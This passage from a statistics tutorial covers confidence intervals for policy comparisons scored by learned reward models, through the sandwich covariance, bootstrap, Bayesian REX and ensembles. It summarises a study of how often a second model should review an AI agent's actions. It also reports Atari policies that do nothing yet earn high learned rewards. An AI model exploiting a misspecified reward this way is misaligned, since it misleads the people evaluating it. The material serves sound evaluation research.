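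Developers sometimes choose which pairs to send to annotators. Liu and colleagues describe designs that choose a batch to maximize the determinant of the total information matrix, which reduces uncertainty about all the weights together. An evaluator comparing two known policies could instead choose pairs that reduce $d^\top\Sigma\,d$, and wouldn't need precise estimates of weights that don't affect the comparison.

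### When the preference model is wrong

The formula for $\Sigma$ assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is true and that every comparison is independent. Newey and McFadden's Theorem 7.1 gives a more general covariance, usually called the *sandwich*, which doesn't require the preference model to be true. For $m$ comparisons it is

$$\Sigma_{\text{sandwich}} = \frac{1}{m}\,H^{-1}\,\Omega\,H^{-1}$$

$H$ is the average curvature of the log-likelihood, and $\Omega$ is the covariance of its slope across comparisons. For comparison $j$ the slope is $(c_j - p_j)z_j$, where $c_j$ is 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. If the Bradley-Terry model is true, $\Omega$ equals $-H$ and the sandwich reduces to the inverse of the Fisher information. Otherwise the two differ, and the evaluator should use the sandwich.

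The sandwich can also allow for annotators who each judge many pairs. The evaluator adds up the slopes for each annotator before calculating $\Omega$, much as Miller adds up the errors of questions about the same passage. Suppose annotators differ in how much they like long answers, with a standard deviation of 1 in their personal length weights, and the standard is the average taste of the population they come from. If the 2,500 comparisons came from 100 annotators judging 25 pairs each, the interval in the example would widen from ±0.18 to roughly ±0.21. If they came from 25 annotators judging 100 pairs each, it would widen to roughly ±0.30, so hiring more annotators helps more than giving the same annotators more pairs.

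The sandwich standard error corrects only the width of the confidence interval. If the preference model is wrong, the learned weights settle around the values that fit best under that model, which are not the true ones, and the interval is centred near those values too.

Real reward models fit the theory less well than this example does. According to Liu and colleagues, the feature vector that feeds the final score has 4,096 entries in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3. With fewer comparisons than features, the data can't determine every weight, and developers have to rely on penalties or early stopping, which bias the weights. Developers also usually train the features along with the weights, so calculating $\Sigma$ for the last layer alone leaves out the error in the features. The evaluator can avoid some of the algebra by retraining the reward model on resampled judgements and seeing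 how the result changes.

Liu and colleagues conclude that valid inference remains a largely open problem when developers collect comparisons adaptively, annotators differ, and the learned reward is used downstream. For a linear reward with separate data, however, the formula is routine, and an evaluator with the preference data can calculate the standard error in a few lines of code.

### The covariance between two values

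When two policies are scored with the same reward model, their separate error bars, which evaluators often publish, aren't enough to judge the difference between them. In the example, uncertainty in the weights gives A's score a standard error of 0.13 and B's a standard error of 0.067, leaving aside the constant that preferences can't determine. The correct interval for the difference is ±0.18, because both scores use the same weights and part of the error cancels. Readers who combine the two standard errors as if they were independent get ±0.29 instead.

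*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) carries out this kind of calculation in full. The paper studies when a second model should check an AI agent's work. In one experiment, an agent running on GPT-5 nano handled customers' orders in a simulated shop. Each time it proposed an action, such as cancelling an order, a virtual coin toss determined whether GPT-6 Luna would review the action first. The researchers used these runs to fit coefficients for how much a review changes the chance of success in different situations. They then used the coefficients to estimate how well other review policies would do, such as one that reviews only requests for order details.

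The estimated value of a review policy has two sources of error here, the variation between runs and the uncertainty in the fitted coefficients. The same runs supply both, so the errors may be correlated and the evaluator can't simply add two variances. Sawarni and colleagues instead calculate each run's total influence on the estimate:

$$u_i = \frac{1}{n}\Big[\big(\text{corrected outcome}_i - \hat V\big) + D^\top \dot\beta_i\Big]$$

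The first part is the run's own deviation from the average. In the second, $\dot\beta_i$ is the run's influence on the fitted coefficients, and $D$ is how much the coefficients affect the total over all runs. The sum of the two parts is Newey and McFadden's $g + G_w\psi$, calculated for each run. To compare two policies, the researchers subtract one policy's $u_i$ from the other's for each run before calculating the spread, so the spread accounts for the covariance.

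They also checked the estimates for nine review policies directly, by running the agent 456 times under each policy and comparing the results with the estimates from 2,280 randomised runs. Both methods found a gain for all nine policies, and the direct estimate fell inside the model-based interval for eight of them. This is reassuring about the method as a whole, although nine policies are too few to establish interval coverage.

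In this study the coefficients describe the effect of a review, and the benchmark's own checks determine success, so there is no learned reward. The same calculation would apply to a reward model whose preference data came from the evaluated runs, with reward weights replacing the coefficients. It would also have the weakness that Sawarni and colleagues note in their intervals for policy gains, which have valid coverage only if the model of review effects has the right form.

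### Right width, wrong centre

All of these corrections widen an interval without moving its centre. *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues, 2024) studies a case in which that is the wrong remedy. Economists use an algorithm to label text or images, then use the labels as explanatory variables in a regression.

Their introductory example is an index of uncertainty about economic policy, measured by the share of newspaper articles that contain certain words. The index is a noisy measure of the true uncertainty in each month. Noise makes the index vary more than the true uncertainty does, so a given change in the index goes with a smaller change in employment, and the regression slope comes out too flat:

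$$\hat\gamma \;\to\; \gamma \times \frac{\text{variance of the true variable}}{\text{variance of the true variable} + \text{variance of the noise}}$$

If the noise variance is 2% of the true variance, the estimated slope is about 2% too small. With enough data, the standard error could be 1% of the slope, so the interval would be off-centre by two standard errors and would contain the true slope less than half the time.

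Battaglia and colleagues prove that when noise and sampling error are of comparable size, the standard error is the same as it would be with the true variable. The interval therefore has the right width but is centred on the wrong value. They found the same thing in real job advertisements, where a language model trained on thousands of human labels had marked the ones that offer remote work. Although the model was highly accurate, most of the uncorrected estimates of the link between remote work and wages in each occupation lay outside the corrected intervals. In a study of how chief executives use their time, they discarded 90% of the information about each executive, and the gap between the uncorrected and corrected estimates grew while the widths of the intervals remained similar.

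Pagan's problem is different because all the observations share the same few estimated coefficients. Errors in those coefficients shift every prediction in a related way, so the final answer varies from one first-step sample to the next. In the newspaper example, each month has its own independent error. These errors largely average out, so they don't increase the scatter, but they flatten the slope every time.

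Battaglia and colleagues conclude that worrying about standard errors is misplaced, and that bias is the main issue. This is right for their setting but too strong for reward models. A reward model applies the same learned weights to every response, as in Pagan's problem, and in the example the correct interval is eight times as wide as the usual one. Independent noise in each response's reward also does no harm to a plain average, because the reward is the thing being averaged and not an explanatory variable. (It would do harm if someone regressed, say, customers' return visits on a judge's helpfulness scores. The slope would be too flat.)

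Systematic error in the reward shifts the estimated difference between policies, which is the centre of the confidence interval. If the annotators in the example favour long answers and the declared standard doesn't, the corrected interval with 250,000 comparisons would be 0.03 ± 0.028. This interval lies entirely above zero, although the true difference is −0.10. Correcting this shift requires outside information, such as trusted labels.

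### Removing bias from the plug-in estimate

Some bias comes from how flexible models learn and can be removed without a second source of ground truth. A penalty that keeps a neural network from overfitting also pulls its predictions away from the data, and this error carries over into a plug-in estimate. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show how to correct for it when the reward is inferred from someone's behavior.

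*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from behaviour. A researcher might watch which treatments a doctor chooses, infer what the doctor is trying to achieve, and ask how well another treatment rule would serve the same aims. The paper assumes that the doctor chooses better actions more often but not always, with probabilities that follow the same kind of exponential rule as the Bradley-Terry model. When only the immediate reward counts, this gives

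$$\log \pi_0(a \mid x) = r(x,a) - C(x)$$

where $\pi_0(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the doctor chooses action $a$ in situation $x$. As with a preference-trained reward, the constant $C(x)$ cancels when one compares two policies in the same situations. An evaluator can therefore use the logarithm of the doctor's choice probabilities as the reward. The paper proves that this also works for tasks with many steps, as long as the comparison keeps the same discount factor and the same rules for how one state leads to the next.

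The evaluator now has to estimate $\pi_0$, and any error in it becomes an error in the reward. Van der Laan and colleagues start from the plug-in estimate and add a correction. In the one-step case it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big[\alpha(x_i,a_i) - \sum_a \hat\pi(a \mid x_i)\,\alpha(x_i,a)\Big]$$

The function $\alpha$ measures how sensitive the answer is to the log probability of each action. The bracket compares the actions the doctor took with those the fitted model predicted, weighted by how much they matter to the answer. With many steps, a further term corrects for errors in predicting the next state.

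Suppose a doctor chooses drug A over drug B 75% of the time, but a heavily penalised model has learned 70%. The question is how much better "always A" is than "always B" by the doctor's own lights. The true answer is $\log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10$, and the plug-in estimate is $\log(0.70/0.30) = 0.85$. In this case $\alpha$ is $1/0.70$ for drug A and $-1/0.30$ for drug B. If the doctor chose A in 75% of a fresh set of decisions, the correction is

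$$0.75 \times \frac{1}{0.70} - 0.25 \times \frac{1}{0.30} - 0 = 0.24$$

The zero is the model's prediction for the same average. The corrected estimate is 1.09, which reduces the error from 0.25 to 0.01. The remaining error depends on squares and products of the estimation errors, which are small when the estimation errors are fairly small. The correction has to use different decisions from those used to fit the model.

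The correction also lets us calculate the standard error from the spread of the terms in brackets. With 1,000 fresh decisions, the standard error is about 0.07, which already includes the uncertainty about the reward. Under the paper's conditions, the resulting intervals are valid in large samples even when a flexible machine-learning model estimates the choice probabilities, and no estimator of the standard kind has a smaller large-sample variance.

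Overlap matters here too, because $\alpha$ has the doctor's choice probability in its denominator. If the doctor gives drug B to one patient in a thousand, each of those patients has a very large effect on the estimate. The paper's theory requires a minimum probability for every action.

The correction also doesn't account for errors in the assumption that links choices to rewards. If a doctor often prescribes drug A out of habit, the method treats the frequent prescribing as evidence of benefit and gives a narrow interval around the estimated benefit.

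## How can resampling or a Bayesian posterior carry reward uncertainty into the result?

The two-step formula needs the covariance of the learned weights, which is hard to calculate when a developer has trained a whole neural network. The *bootstrap* avoids this calculation by repeatedly resampling the data already collected, which imitates hiring new annotators many times to see how much the result changes. The evaluator draws items at random *with replacement*, so the same item can appear twice while another is missing. Each resampled dataset then differs from the original roughly as the original differs from the population it came from.

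### The two-level bootstrap

An evaluation with a learned reward uses two datasets, the preference data and the evaluation prompts, and the evaluator resamples both. Suppose policies A and B have already answered the evaluation prompts.

1. Draw annotators with replacement, as many as in the original data, and take all the comparisons that each one made.
2. Train a new reward model on those comparisons, with the original settings.
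3. Draw evaluation prompts with replacement, as many as in the original set.
4. Score both policies' responses to the drawn prompts with the new reward model.
5. Average the difference, A minus B, over the prompts and store that single number.
6. Repeat the whole procedure, ideally a thousand times or more, and sort the stored numbers. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of a 95% interval.

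Drawing whole annotators keeps together the comparisons that share one person's tastes. If the comparisons are grouped by prompt, the evaluator should draw whole prompts in step 1 instead. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) resample by prompt when they calibrate an AI judge to a small set of trusted labels, and they refit the calibration in each of 2,000 resamples.

Scoring both policies on the same prompts also cancels the arbitrary constant that each retrained model adds to a prompt's rewards. Otherwise, differences in these constants between models would add meaningless scatter to the results.

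In the running example, where A writes longer but worse answers than B, the stored differences would scatter around 0.03 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, as the formula predicts. If the evaluator kept the original reward model and resampled only the prompts, the standard deviation would be 0.011, which is the usual error bar. Resampling the judgements and the prompts separately shows which to spend money on.

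Some statisticians prefer to reflect the percentiles around the original estimate. If the estimate is 0.03 and the percentiles are −0.10 and 0.25, the reflected interval runs from −0.19 to 0.16. They reason that if resampled estimates tend to exceed the original, the original probably exceeds the truth by a similar amount.

### Average first, then measure the spread

Step 5 stores one number per retrained model, and the order of operations matters a lot. Uncertainty can be understated if we first measure how much the retrained models disagree about each response and then treat these disagreements as independent errors that average out. For example, if the retrained models' scores for a typical response have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the policy gave 1,000 responses, this method gives a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{1000} = 0.016$.

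The errors aren't independent, because one retrained model supplies all 1,000 scores. If it has learned too high a weight for length, it overrates every long response at once. When the errors on any two responses have correlation $\rho$, the standard error of the average is

$$s\,\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

where $s$ is the spread for a single response and $n$ is the number of responses. With $\rho = 0.3$ this comes to 0.27, about 17 times the shortcut's answer. More responses barely help, since only the second term shrinks. As far as reward error is concerned, these 1,000 responses are worth about 3.3 responses with independent errors.

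The same arithmetic applies to panels of AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges, which made the panel worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test. (There the correlation is between different judges on the same item, whereas here it is between different responses scored by the same model.)

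An evaluator who averages each retrained model's scores before measuring the spread across models does not have to estimate $\rho$, because any correlation already affects those averages and therefore their spread.

### Two policies or two training methods

The procedure above keeps the responses of A and B fixed, so it answers a question about two particular policies. A researcher who has invented a training method usually wants to know whether the method tends to produce better policies. For that, each resample has to include training a new policy with each method and generating new responses. The interval then describes the training procedures, and it is usually wider because it includes the luck of each training run. (Using the same reward model to train a policy and to score it causes a further problem, which resampling doesn't solve.)

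The two questions can have different answers. Suppose two methods are equally good on average, but the value of the policy each produces has a standard deviation of 0.2 across runs. Two policies, one from each method, would then typically differ in value by 0.2 or 0.3. A precise evaluation would correctly show that one policy is better, and a developer choosing which to release should act on that result. But the developer would be wrong to conclude that the method that produced the better policy is the better method.

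Published intervals often describe how well a training method performs. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), for example, compares ways of training a summariser and bootstraps its 95% intervals from three training runs of each. Three runs are very few for a bootstrap, because with three independent results the bootstrap variance of the mean is on average only two thirds of the true variance.

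### When the bootstrap fails

Kostrikov and Nachum (2020), in *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, worked out when bootstrap intervals are valid in a related problem: estimating a new policy's value from records of another policy acting in the same environment. The records include the rewards, so nobody has to infer them from preferences. The evaluator uses the records to estimate the reward for each action in each situation and the chance of each next situation, then calculates the new policy's value in this reconstructed environment. This is a plug-in estimate, so errors in the reconstruction carry over into the result, as errors in a learned reward do.

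Kostrikov and Nachum prove that interval coverage approaches the stated level as the data grow if rewards are bounded and every combination of situation and action that the new policy can reach occurs in the data with at least some fixed minimum probability. Earlier work often uses a weaker overlap condition that only limits how much more often the new policy reaches a combination than the old one did, but they show that this isn't enough. They also admit that their minimum-probability condition almost never holds when situations or actions vary continuously.

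When overlap is poor, the estimate no longer changes smoothly with the data. If an action never appears in the records, the evaluator has to use a default value for it. A single appearance replaces the default with whatever reward happened to follow, and the estimate jumps.

A resample can leave out every comparison that involves a rare type of response. Suppose only three of 2,500 comparisons involve responses in verse. If the evaluator resamples individual comparisons, about 5% of the resamples contain none of the three, and reward models trained on those resamples give verse scores that depend on the training method's defaults. If only one comparison involves verse, this happens in about 37% of resamples.

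The bootstrap is most misleading when the data contain no relevant information. Suppose, as before, that the two responses in every training pair are equally long, and that the developer trains a linear reward with a penalty on large weights. The learned weight on length is then zero in every resample, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty about it, whereas the Fisher information formula gives an infinite variance.

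Penalties also shift the centre of the interval. Kostrikov and Nachum smooth their estimates by blending them with a fixed default, and prove that the bootstrap then works whatever the overlap. But the resulting interval is for the blended quantity, not the policy's value. In their experiments with simulated robots, one method's intervals diverged without such measures. The intervals were stable with them but sometimes missed the true value, as on HalfCheetah, a running task.

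Bootstrap intervals can also be unreliable when the sample is small. A dataset with one record has only one possible resample, so its bootstrap interval is a single point. Similarly, if one person made all the comparisons, resampling by annotator adds no first-step error to the interval, however unusual that person's judgments are. On Frozen Lake, a small grid game, Kostrikov and Nachum built intervals from 200 separate datasets and checked how many contained the true value. Coverage was close to the intended level with plenty of data but fell far short with fewer than 50 episodes.

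They largely fixed this by adding two copies of every record before resampling, one with a slightly higher reward and one with a slightly lower reward. Coverage was then slightly too high. The fix doesn't carry over directly to preference data, because those data contain choices and no observed rewards.

Other researchers have extended the theory to more flexible models. *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (Hao, Ji and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in large samples, the bootstrap reproduces the distribution of errors for fitted Q-evaluation, which learns a policy's long-run value through repeated regressions. *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators* (2022) extends this to differentiable models, which include many neural networks. Both papers again start from data with observed rewards.

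### Cheaper substitutes

Retraining a large reward model a thousand times is rarely affordable. Lam (2022), in *A Cheap Bootstrap Method for Fast Inference*, shows that a handful of retrainings can be enough. The evaluator measures how far each resampled estimate $\hat\Delta_b$ lies from the original estimate $\hat\Delta$:

$$S^2 = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big(\hat\Delta_b - \hat\Delta\big)^2, \qquad \text{interval} = \hat\Delta \pm t_B\, S$$

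Here $B$ is the number of resamples and $t_B$ comes from Student's t-distribution with $B$ degrees of freedom, which allows for the uncertainty in $S$. Suppose the original difference in the running example was 0.03, and five retrainings give differences of 0.12, −0.05, 0.00, 0.15 and −0.06. Then $S$ is 0.087, $t_5$ is 2.57, and the interval is 0.03 ± 0.22, compared with ±0.18 from the formula.

Lam proves that coverage is correct in large samples for any number of resamples $B$, even 1, but using fewer resamples makes the interval wider. Compared with unlimited resampling, the interval is on average about five times as wide with one resample, 25% wider with five and 11% wider with ten. In a simple test with 100 data points and five resamples, Lam's intervals contained the true value 92% of the time, compared with 69% for ordinary percentile intervals.

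The method requires the same smoothness as the ordinary bootstrap, so it doesn't help with poor overlap. *Bootstrap in High Dimension with Low Computation* (2022) extends the guarantee to problems with about as many parameters as data points, which matters for reward models with thousands of features.

Another option is the *fold jackknife*, which Landesberg and Narayan use for their calibrated judge. The evaluator splits the judgements into, say, five folds, retrains five times with a different fold left out each time, and recalculates the result. For $K$ folds, the first-step variance is

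$$\frac{K-1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\hat\Delta^{(-k)} - \bar\Delta\big)^2$$

where $\hat\Delta^{(-k)}$ is the result without fold $k$ and $\bar\Delta$ is the mean of these results. If the five results are 0.01, 0.09, −0.04, 0.07 and 0.02, the variance is 0.0085. Adding the second-step variance of 0.000125 gives a standard error of 0.093. With five folds the formula gives 3.2 times the ordinary sample variance of the results, because any two of the retrained models share most of their data and so differ less than models trained on fresh samples would.

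The jackknife accounts for variance but not for bias in the plug-in estimate, and Landesberg and Narayan found that its intervals contained the true value too rarely. Five folds also give only a rough estimate of the variance, so a multiplier of 1.96 is too small.

Each repetition can also use less time or memory. Hao and colleagues train on smaller resamples, which cut the running time by a factor of about ten. *Online Bootstrap Inference For Policy Evaluation In Reinforcement Learning* (Ramprasad, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that multiplies each observation's influence by a random weight as it arrives, which avoids storing the data. A reward model's developer could likewise give each annotator a random positive weight in training, so that no rare comparison drops out completely, though this can't supply comparisons that nobody made.

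*Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates new datasets from the fitted model instead of resampling the original data. For preference data, the equivalent would be to simulate annotators' choices with the fitted Bradley-Terry model. The resulting interval would be too narrow if real annotators are less consistent than the model predicts or share errors that the model omits.

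The fastest approach is to freeze the network and refit only its last layer on each resample. This refit is a logistic regression that takes seconds, so an evaluator can use thousands of resamples. The resulting interval leaves out errors in the features, just as the last-layer formula does.

### Bayesian REX

With the rest of the network frozen, an evaluator can also use a Bayesian *posterior* over the last-layer weights instead of resampling. The posterior is a probability distribution that describes how plausible each set of weights is given the observed preferences. It is proportional to the *prior*, which describes how plausible each set of weights was beforehand, multiplied by the probability of the observed preferences under those weights.

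Bayesian Reward Extrapolation, or Bayesian REX, applies this idea to Atari games. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) introduced the algorithm, and *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) improved it. It learns from 12 ranked recordings of mediocre play, which yield 66 pairwise preferences, without access to the game's score.

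In the 2020 version, a neural network first learns to summarise the screen in 64 numbers, called features, and the researchers then freeze it. The reward at each moment is a weighted sum of these features, so a recording's total reward is the same weighted sum of its feature totals. The Bradley-Terry model turns the total rewards into the probability of each preference.

The algorithm then samples weights by *Markov chain Monte Carlo*. It starts from random weights, proposes a small random change and compares the posterior probabilities before and after. It always accepts a change that makes the weights more probable, and accepts one that makes them half as probable half the time. Over many steps, it visits each region of weights in proportion to that region's posterior probability. Because the features never change, generating 100,000 sets of weights takes about five minutes on a laptop.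 An older method, which had to solve the game for each candidate reward, would have needed more than ten hours to generate a single set.

To evaluate a policy, Brown and colleagues let it play 100 games and average its total features. This gives its feature expectations $\Phi_\pi$, and each sampled set of weights $w_i$ then gives one policy value:

$$V_i = w_i^\top \Phi_\pi$$

The method sorts these values and reports their mean and 5th percentile. The 5th percentile is a lower bound that the policy's value exceeds with 95% posterior probability. The method correctly averages over games before measuring the spread across reward weights. However, it treats the average features from 100 games as exact, so the bound leaves out the sampling error in those averages. An evaluator could include this error by resampling the games for each set of weights.

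The hardest test was a policy that does nothing. In some games, a player who never acts survives until the emulator times out, so a learned reward that adds a little for every moment of survival gives this policy a large total. The table compares it with other policies, using the same posterior for every policy within a game. "Partly trained" policies learned from the real score for a while, and "fully trained" ones learned from the most probable reward.

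| Game and version | Policy | True score | Posterior mean | 5% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, 2019 | Does nothing | 0 | 6,256.2 | −134.9 |
| | Partly trained (weakest) | 2.2 | 0.8 | −1.7 |
| | Fully trained | 419.7 | 2,030.4 | 75.7 |
| Breakout, 2020 | Does nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| | Partly trained (weakest) | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| | Fully trained | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 |
| Beam Rider, 2020 | Does nothing | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
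| | Partly trained (best) | 2,586.7 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Seaquest, 2020 | Does nothing | 0 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 |
| | Partly trained (best) | 887.6 | 55.8 | 25.3 |

In the 2019 Breakout test, the do-nothing policy never releases the ball. Its mean alone would rank it far above a policy that actually scores about 420 points, but its lower bound revealed the risk by falling well below that of even the weakest trained policy. The same thing happened in Beam Rider, where the do-nothing policy lasts for nearly 100,000 steps, so a small uncertainty about the reward per step becomes a large uncertainty about the total.

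The bounds were less reliable in the later Breakout test. The do-nothing policy's bound was slightly better than the weakest trained policy's, and the excellent fully trained policy had by far the worst bound. Brown and colleagues suggest this happened because the best recording scored only 32 points, so the rankings gave little evidence about whether breaking the upper bricks is good. A low bound can therefore mean either that a policy is bad or that it is unlike anything the annotators have judged. In Seaquest the bound failed outright, because nearly all the plausible reward functions assigned a very high value to doing nothing.

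A few more judgements fixed both problems. In Seaquest, the researchers added one ranked recording of the do-nothing policy, and the policy's mean fell to −321.7 and its bound to −578.2. In Breakout, they added one recording of each disputed policy. The fully trained policy's bound rose from −370.2 to 289.1, and the do-nothing policy's fell to −13.5. Such bounds may be more useful for deciding what to label next than for ranking policies.

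### What the posterior assumes

Brown and colleagues say that their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the preferences are accurate and the random search has explored the plausible weights properly. In their experiments, the rankings came from the true game scores, so they avoided the mistakes human annotators would make. The algorithm allows for such mistakes only through a setting that controls how reliably people choose the better recording. The researchers fixed this setting at 1 and also fixed the overall size of the weights, so the data couldn't adjust the reliability. A different setting would have given wider or narrower bounds from the same rankings.

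The 66 preferences also all follow from one ranking of 12 recordings, which 11 comparisons between neighbours would determine. Treating them as independent evidence probably makes the posterior too narrow, much as ignoring that the same annotators judge many pairs makes a standard error too small.

When overlap is poor, a posterior can include uncertainty that the bootstrap misses. Suppose again that the responses in every training pair are equally long. The penalised bootstrap then shows no uncertainty about the length weight, but the weight's posterior is the same as its prior, if the prior treats the weights as independent. With a prior standard deviation of 0.5, and policies that differ by 0.60 in length, this alone contributes ±0.59 to the interval. That is better than reporting no uncertainty, though the number comes entirely from the evaluator's choice of prior. With plenty of data,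 a weak prior and a correct preference model, the prior hardly matters, and the posterior gives nearly the same interval as the two-step formula.

Neither method can make up for a missing feature. If the frozen network doesn't encode whether the ball is in play, no set of weights can reward releasing it. Brown and Niekum found that the posterior was less useful for ranking policies in some games and suspected that their features, trained only to reproduce the rankings, had overfitted. In the 2020 version, Brown and colleagues therefore also trained the network to predict the player's actions and the next screen, among other tasks. They left the question of how to detect a missing relevant feature to future work.

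## Does disagreement within an ensemble measure reward error?

An *ensemble* is a set of reward models trained for the same task. Developers usually score each response with every member, then use the average as the reward and the spread as a measure of its uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways of measuring a reward model's uncertainty, describes ensembles as the most common approach. They are easy to build because a developer can train the same reward model several times. But the spread can only reveal errors that the members don't share, so what it measures depends on what the developer varied among them.

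### What the members have in common

A *seed* is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the network's starting weights and the order of the data. If the members differ only in their seeds, the spread shows how much the reward depends on those choices. It doesn't show whether the developer collected enough judgements, because every member learned from the same ones. In the running example, the linear reward's training problem has a single best solution, so every seed gives a length weight of 0.2 and the spread is zero, even though that weight has a standard error of 0.15.

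Training each member on a different resample of the judgements, as the bootstrap does, reveals this sampling error. Starting the members from different pretrained models reveals how much the reward depends on features learned before preference training. The ensembles that need the least compute share one frozen network and vary only the output layer, so their spread doesn't include any error in the features.

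| What varies | What the spread can reveal | What the members still share |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Luck in the training run | Preference data, pretrained model |
| Preference sample | Error from having too few judgements | Pretrained model |
| Pretrained model | Dependence on the pretrained features | Preference data |
| Output layer only | Luck or sampling error in that layer | All the features |

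In each case, the members also share the annotators' biases and any error in the assumed link between rewards and choices.

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much the pretraining seed affects reward models. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes, changing only the seed. They then trained five reward models from each copy on each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out pairs of summaries, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point at every size. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time.

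When one model picked a response, models that shared its pretraining seed scored that response higher than models with other pretraining seeds did. An ensemble that varied only the seed used after pretraining would therefore have made the chosen responses look more reliable than they were.

Ensemble members can also disagree just because each adds its own arbitrary constant to all its rewards on a prompt. Centring the rewards near zero in training limits this, though *RewardUQ* notes that developers often overlook that step. In a policy comparison, the constants cancel if the evaluator calculates the difference between the policies separately for each member.

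### When to divide the spread by the square root of the number of members

The average of $K$ independent measurements has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{K}$, where $s$ is their spread. Whether this formula applies to an ensemble depends on which error the evaluator wants to describe. Suppose member $k$ estimates the difference in value between policies A and B, and that

$$\hat\Delta_k = \Delta + a + u_k$$

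Here $\Delta$ is the true difference, $a$ is the error from the particular preference data that all members used, and $u_k$ is the noise from member $k$'s seed. Averaging the members reduces the seed noise by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$ but leaves $a$ unchanged.

For example, suppose a developer replaces the linear reward in the running example with a neural network and trains it with five seeds on the same comparisons. The five models put A ahead by 0.08, −0.02, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.03. The average is 0.03 and the spread is 0.038, so the seed noise in the average is $0.038/\sqrt{5} = 0.017$. That division is legitimate. But if sampling error in the preference data has a standard error of about 0.09, as it did for the linear reward, the total first-step standard error is still about 0.09. An evaluator who reported 0.017 would have left out nearly all of it. (If the evaluator scores the policies with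 only one of the five models, the seed noise is the full 0.038.)

When ensemble members come from bootstrap resamples, their spread is already the standard error, so it shouldn't be divided by the square root of the number of members. Averaging 100 bootstrap members adds no preference data, and dividing their spread of 0.09 by 10 would make the interval ten times too narrow.

Averaging does reduce sampling error in one case, when the developer splits the 2,500 comparisons into five separate batches and trains one member on each. The members' sampling errors are then independent, so the evaluator should divide a member's standard error by $\sqrt{5}$. But each member has only 500 comparisons, so its standard error is about 0.20 instead of 0.09. Dividing by $\sqrt{5}$ brings it back to 0.09, the same as for a single model trained on all the data.

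### Ten heads on one network

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, show that reward models with the same settings and training data can disagree a great deal. They trained Gemma-2B-it, a small Google language model, as a reward model on about 50,000 preference pairs from several public datasets. They then added nine more output layers, or *heads*, froze the rest of the network and continued training all ten heads on the same pairs, with each head giving its own score.

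The researchers scored preferred responses from the chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning parts of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The variance of the ten scores for a single response ranged from 3 to 14 and averaged above 4 on every part. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2 points, which is large because a 2-point gap between two responses corresponds to an 88% probability that the higher-scoring one is preferred.

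Some of the disagreement could come from the arbitrary constants. But *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) reports that the heads also disagreed substantially about the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses to the same prompt, and the constants can't change that gap.

Both papers attribute the disagreement partly to the limited amount of preference data. This seems doubtful, because all ten heads learned from the same data. With fixed features and far more comparisons than features, ten linear heads should normally reach nearly the same weights if training runs long enough. These heads trained for only half a pass through the data, so most of their disagreement probably comes from random starting weights that training hadn't yet corrected. Longer training might have removed the disagreement without making the reward more accurate.

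The same design could also hide errors, since all ten heads would lack any feature that the frozen network had missed.

### Comparing methods

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of producing a reward and an uncertainty for each response:

- an ensemble of 20 small neural networks that read the features of one frozen language model
- an ensemble of eight *LoRA adapters*, small sets of added weights that change how the whole language model behaves
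- *Monte Carlo dropout*, which switches off random parts of one trained model and measures how much its scores change over 20 tries
- a Bayesian linear head, which uses a bell-shaped approximation to the posterior over the last layer's weights

The researchers trained each on three preference datasets with between 62,000 and 273,000 examples and tested them on RewardBench. The starting models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters and were either general-purpose Qwen 3 language models or Skywork models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs.

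Each method gives an interval for each response's reward. A prediction about a pair counts as confident if the two intervals don't overlap, and as true if the response that people preferred has the higher reward. A good method is confident when it is right and unconfident when it is wrong. The study combines these in a ranking score:

$$RS_\alpha = \frac{CT}{T + \alpha F} - \frac{CF}{F + \alpha T}$$

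$T$ and $F$ are the numbers of true and false predictions, and $CT$ and $CF$ are the numbers of each that were confident. With $\alpha = 0$, the score depends only on how well confidence separates true from false predictions. Higher values of $\alpha$ give more weight to overall accuracy, and the researchers used 0.2. With that value, if a method gets 80 of 100 pairs right and is confident about 40 of those and 4 of its 20 mistakes, its score is $40/84 - 4/36 = 0.37$.

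The study also measures calibration. If a model predicts an 80% chance of a preference for many pairs, but people have that preference in only 72% of them, the gap is 8 percentage points. The *expected calibration error* averages such gaps over all levels of predicted probability. A similar measure for intervals counts only cases where the real share falls outside the interval, such as a real share of 88% when the upper bound is 85%. A model that always gave bounds of 0% and 100% would get a perfect result on this measure, but its ranking score would be zero because it would never be confident.

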